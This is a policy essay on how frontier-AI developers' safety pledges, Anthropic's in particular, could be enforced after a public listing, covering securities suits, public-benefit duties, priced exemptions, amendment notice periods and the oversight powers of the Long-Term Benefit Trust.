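Investors would still find it hard to win a case about the threshold itself. Anthropic based its determination on what it expected of future models, which makes it an opinion. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, although it can be misleading if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A plaintiff would therefore have to focus on what Anthropic knew and left out. If the case survived an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiff could demand internal records, which could make a private test result verifiable.

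Since a 2023 ruling, buyers who sue under this part of the law must also show that their shares came from the registered offering. The Tech Portal reported that employees could sell some of their existing shares from the first day, so people who bought on the exchange may not be able to tell whether their shares came from the offering or from employees.

This law lets investors sue for money they lost on their shares, but it does not let members of the public sue. Someone harmed by a released model would have to rely on other laws. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a suit brought under other laws, in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Investors' interests also differ from the public's. If a company openly told investors it would ignore its own threshold,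 it would have misled nobody, and its shares might rise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce this duty. At the offer price that is about 24,000 shares, which a campaign group could afford. But the law protects a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it unless no sensible person would have approved it. The same duty protects a decision to pause. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted, the prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so they could hardly complain that it had hidden this.

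### Putting a price on leaving

A pledge could also let the developer depart from it openly, for a price. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) gives the classic argument for this approach. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the right to overrule the banker at a cost. In ordinary times, overruling is not worth the cost, so the banker sets policy freely. In a severe crisis it would be, and the banker, anticipating this, adjusts policy just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann found that the best cost is above zero, because otherwise the banker would have no real independence, but low enough that the government could still overrule the banker in some circumstances.

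Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a related argument about trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that promises low tariffs may suddenly face strong pressure from an industry at home. Without an escape clause, it might refuse to sign the treaty or abandon it later. With one, it can raise a tariff for a while, bear a cost such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the agreement. Governments will use the clause all the time if the cost is too low and break the treaty if it is too high.

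Under this arrangement, nobody has to verify the government's excuse, because only a government under real pressure will want to pay. But its partners must be able to see that it has departed from the agreement. With a tariff they can, because exporters notice it immediately. A developer that departs from its pledge by interpreting a trigger in its own favor leaves no such sign.

Suppose the numerical model has a third option, in which a developer that does not want to pause can openly invoke an exemption for a fee of 12 and owe no penalty. The entries show the developer's best choice and what it gains.

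| Value of continuing | Evidence in the disputed band (0.6 to 0.8) | Evidence above the band |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Disputes the trigger and gains 7 | Pauses |
| 15 | Disputes the trigger and gains 12 | Pays the fee and gains 3 |
| 30 | Disputes the trigger and gains 27 | Pays the fee and gains 18 |

In the disputed band, the developer can deny that the trigger has fired at an expected cost of 3, so it never pays the fee of 12. The fee would become attractive only if outsiders could prove a breach more than 40 percent of the time (12 ÷ 30). Above the band, a developer for which continuing is worth 30 would have broken the pledge anyway, and now it continues openly and pays the fee. But a developer for which continuing is worth 15 would have paused to avoid the expected penalty of 24, and the fee lets it continue instead.

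A fee works better alongside a default that outsiders can check. Suppose a developer must wait 60 days before releasing any new frontier model unless it pays 12, and releasing early without paying costs 30. Anyone can see the release date, so disputing it is useless. A developer that would gain 5 by skipping the wait will wait, one that would gain 15 will pay, and nobody has to interpret a biology test. Like any proxy trigger, though, this rule also delays harmless models.

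A price may also change how people regard the rule. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centers introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals rose and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. A developer that had paid for its exemption might similarly feel that it owed the public nothing more. For a risk of mass death, no fee that a company could afford would come close to the harm, so priced exits are better suited to rules that require delays or extra testing than to the last barrier before a catastrophe.

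### Making a pledge harder to rewrite

These penalties and fees matter little if the developer can change the pledge first. SB 53 permits amendments but requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of an important change, so a change can take effect before the public learns of it. The European code requires developers to keep a changelog and send updates to the Commission within days, but they do not need the Commission's consent.

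A notice period would stop a developer from loosening a rule just as it begins to apply. Under a 90-day notice period, the narrower ASL-3 security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could check compliance from the dates alone. The period should apply only to changes that loosen a rule, since a developer that discovers a new danger ought to tighten its rules at once. Some revisions, like Anthropic's in July 2026, do both, and a sensible default would be to treat them as loosening.

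The notice clause must also cover itself, or the developer could delete it first. State laws might help, because a developer that writes a notice period into the framework it publishes under SB 53 has to follow it like any other clause. But the vagueness incentive implies that few developers will volunteer one, so legislators would probably have to require it.

Publishing a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts takes less effort. It would have shown readers that Anthropic dropped its promise about tests in March 2025. But a comparison shows only changes in wording, so it would miss a developer quietly reinterpreting the same words.

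Requiring an independent body's consent to amendments would be a stronger check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a candidate because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the policy in force in 2025, the board consulted the trustees about amendments but did not need their agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, which also falls short of a veto.

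The Trust's main power is to choose directors, and since the listing it has had the right to choose four of the seven. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. Its majority has also been uncertain. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October and that the chief executive could break a tie. That left three directors on each side, so the founders' side would have prevailed in a tied vote. Like all the company's directors, those the Trust elects must balance the interests of shareholders and the public, so they need not vote as the trustees would.

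It is also unclear how secure the Trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post about the earlier structure, collected statements that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such provision in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Under the new structure, the founders can overrule the Trust only with the support of employees, who vote through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz notes that the number of these shares each employee holds depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes would thus keep less of the profit from a release, although their charities would receive more if the share price rose.

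Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, so pressure from the stock market is unlikely to force an amendment. The people who could remove the check are the ones who run the company and build its models. This arrangement protects a pledge against outsiders who care only about profit, but protects it much less if the founders themselves decide the pledge is wrong.
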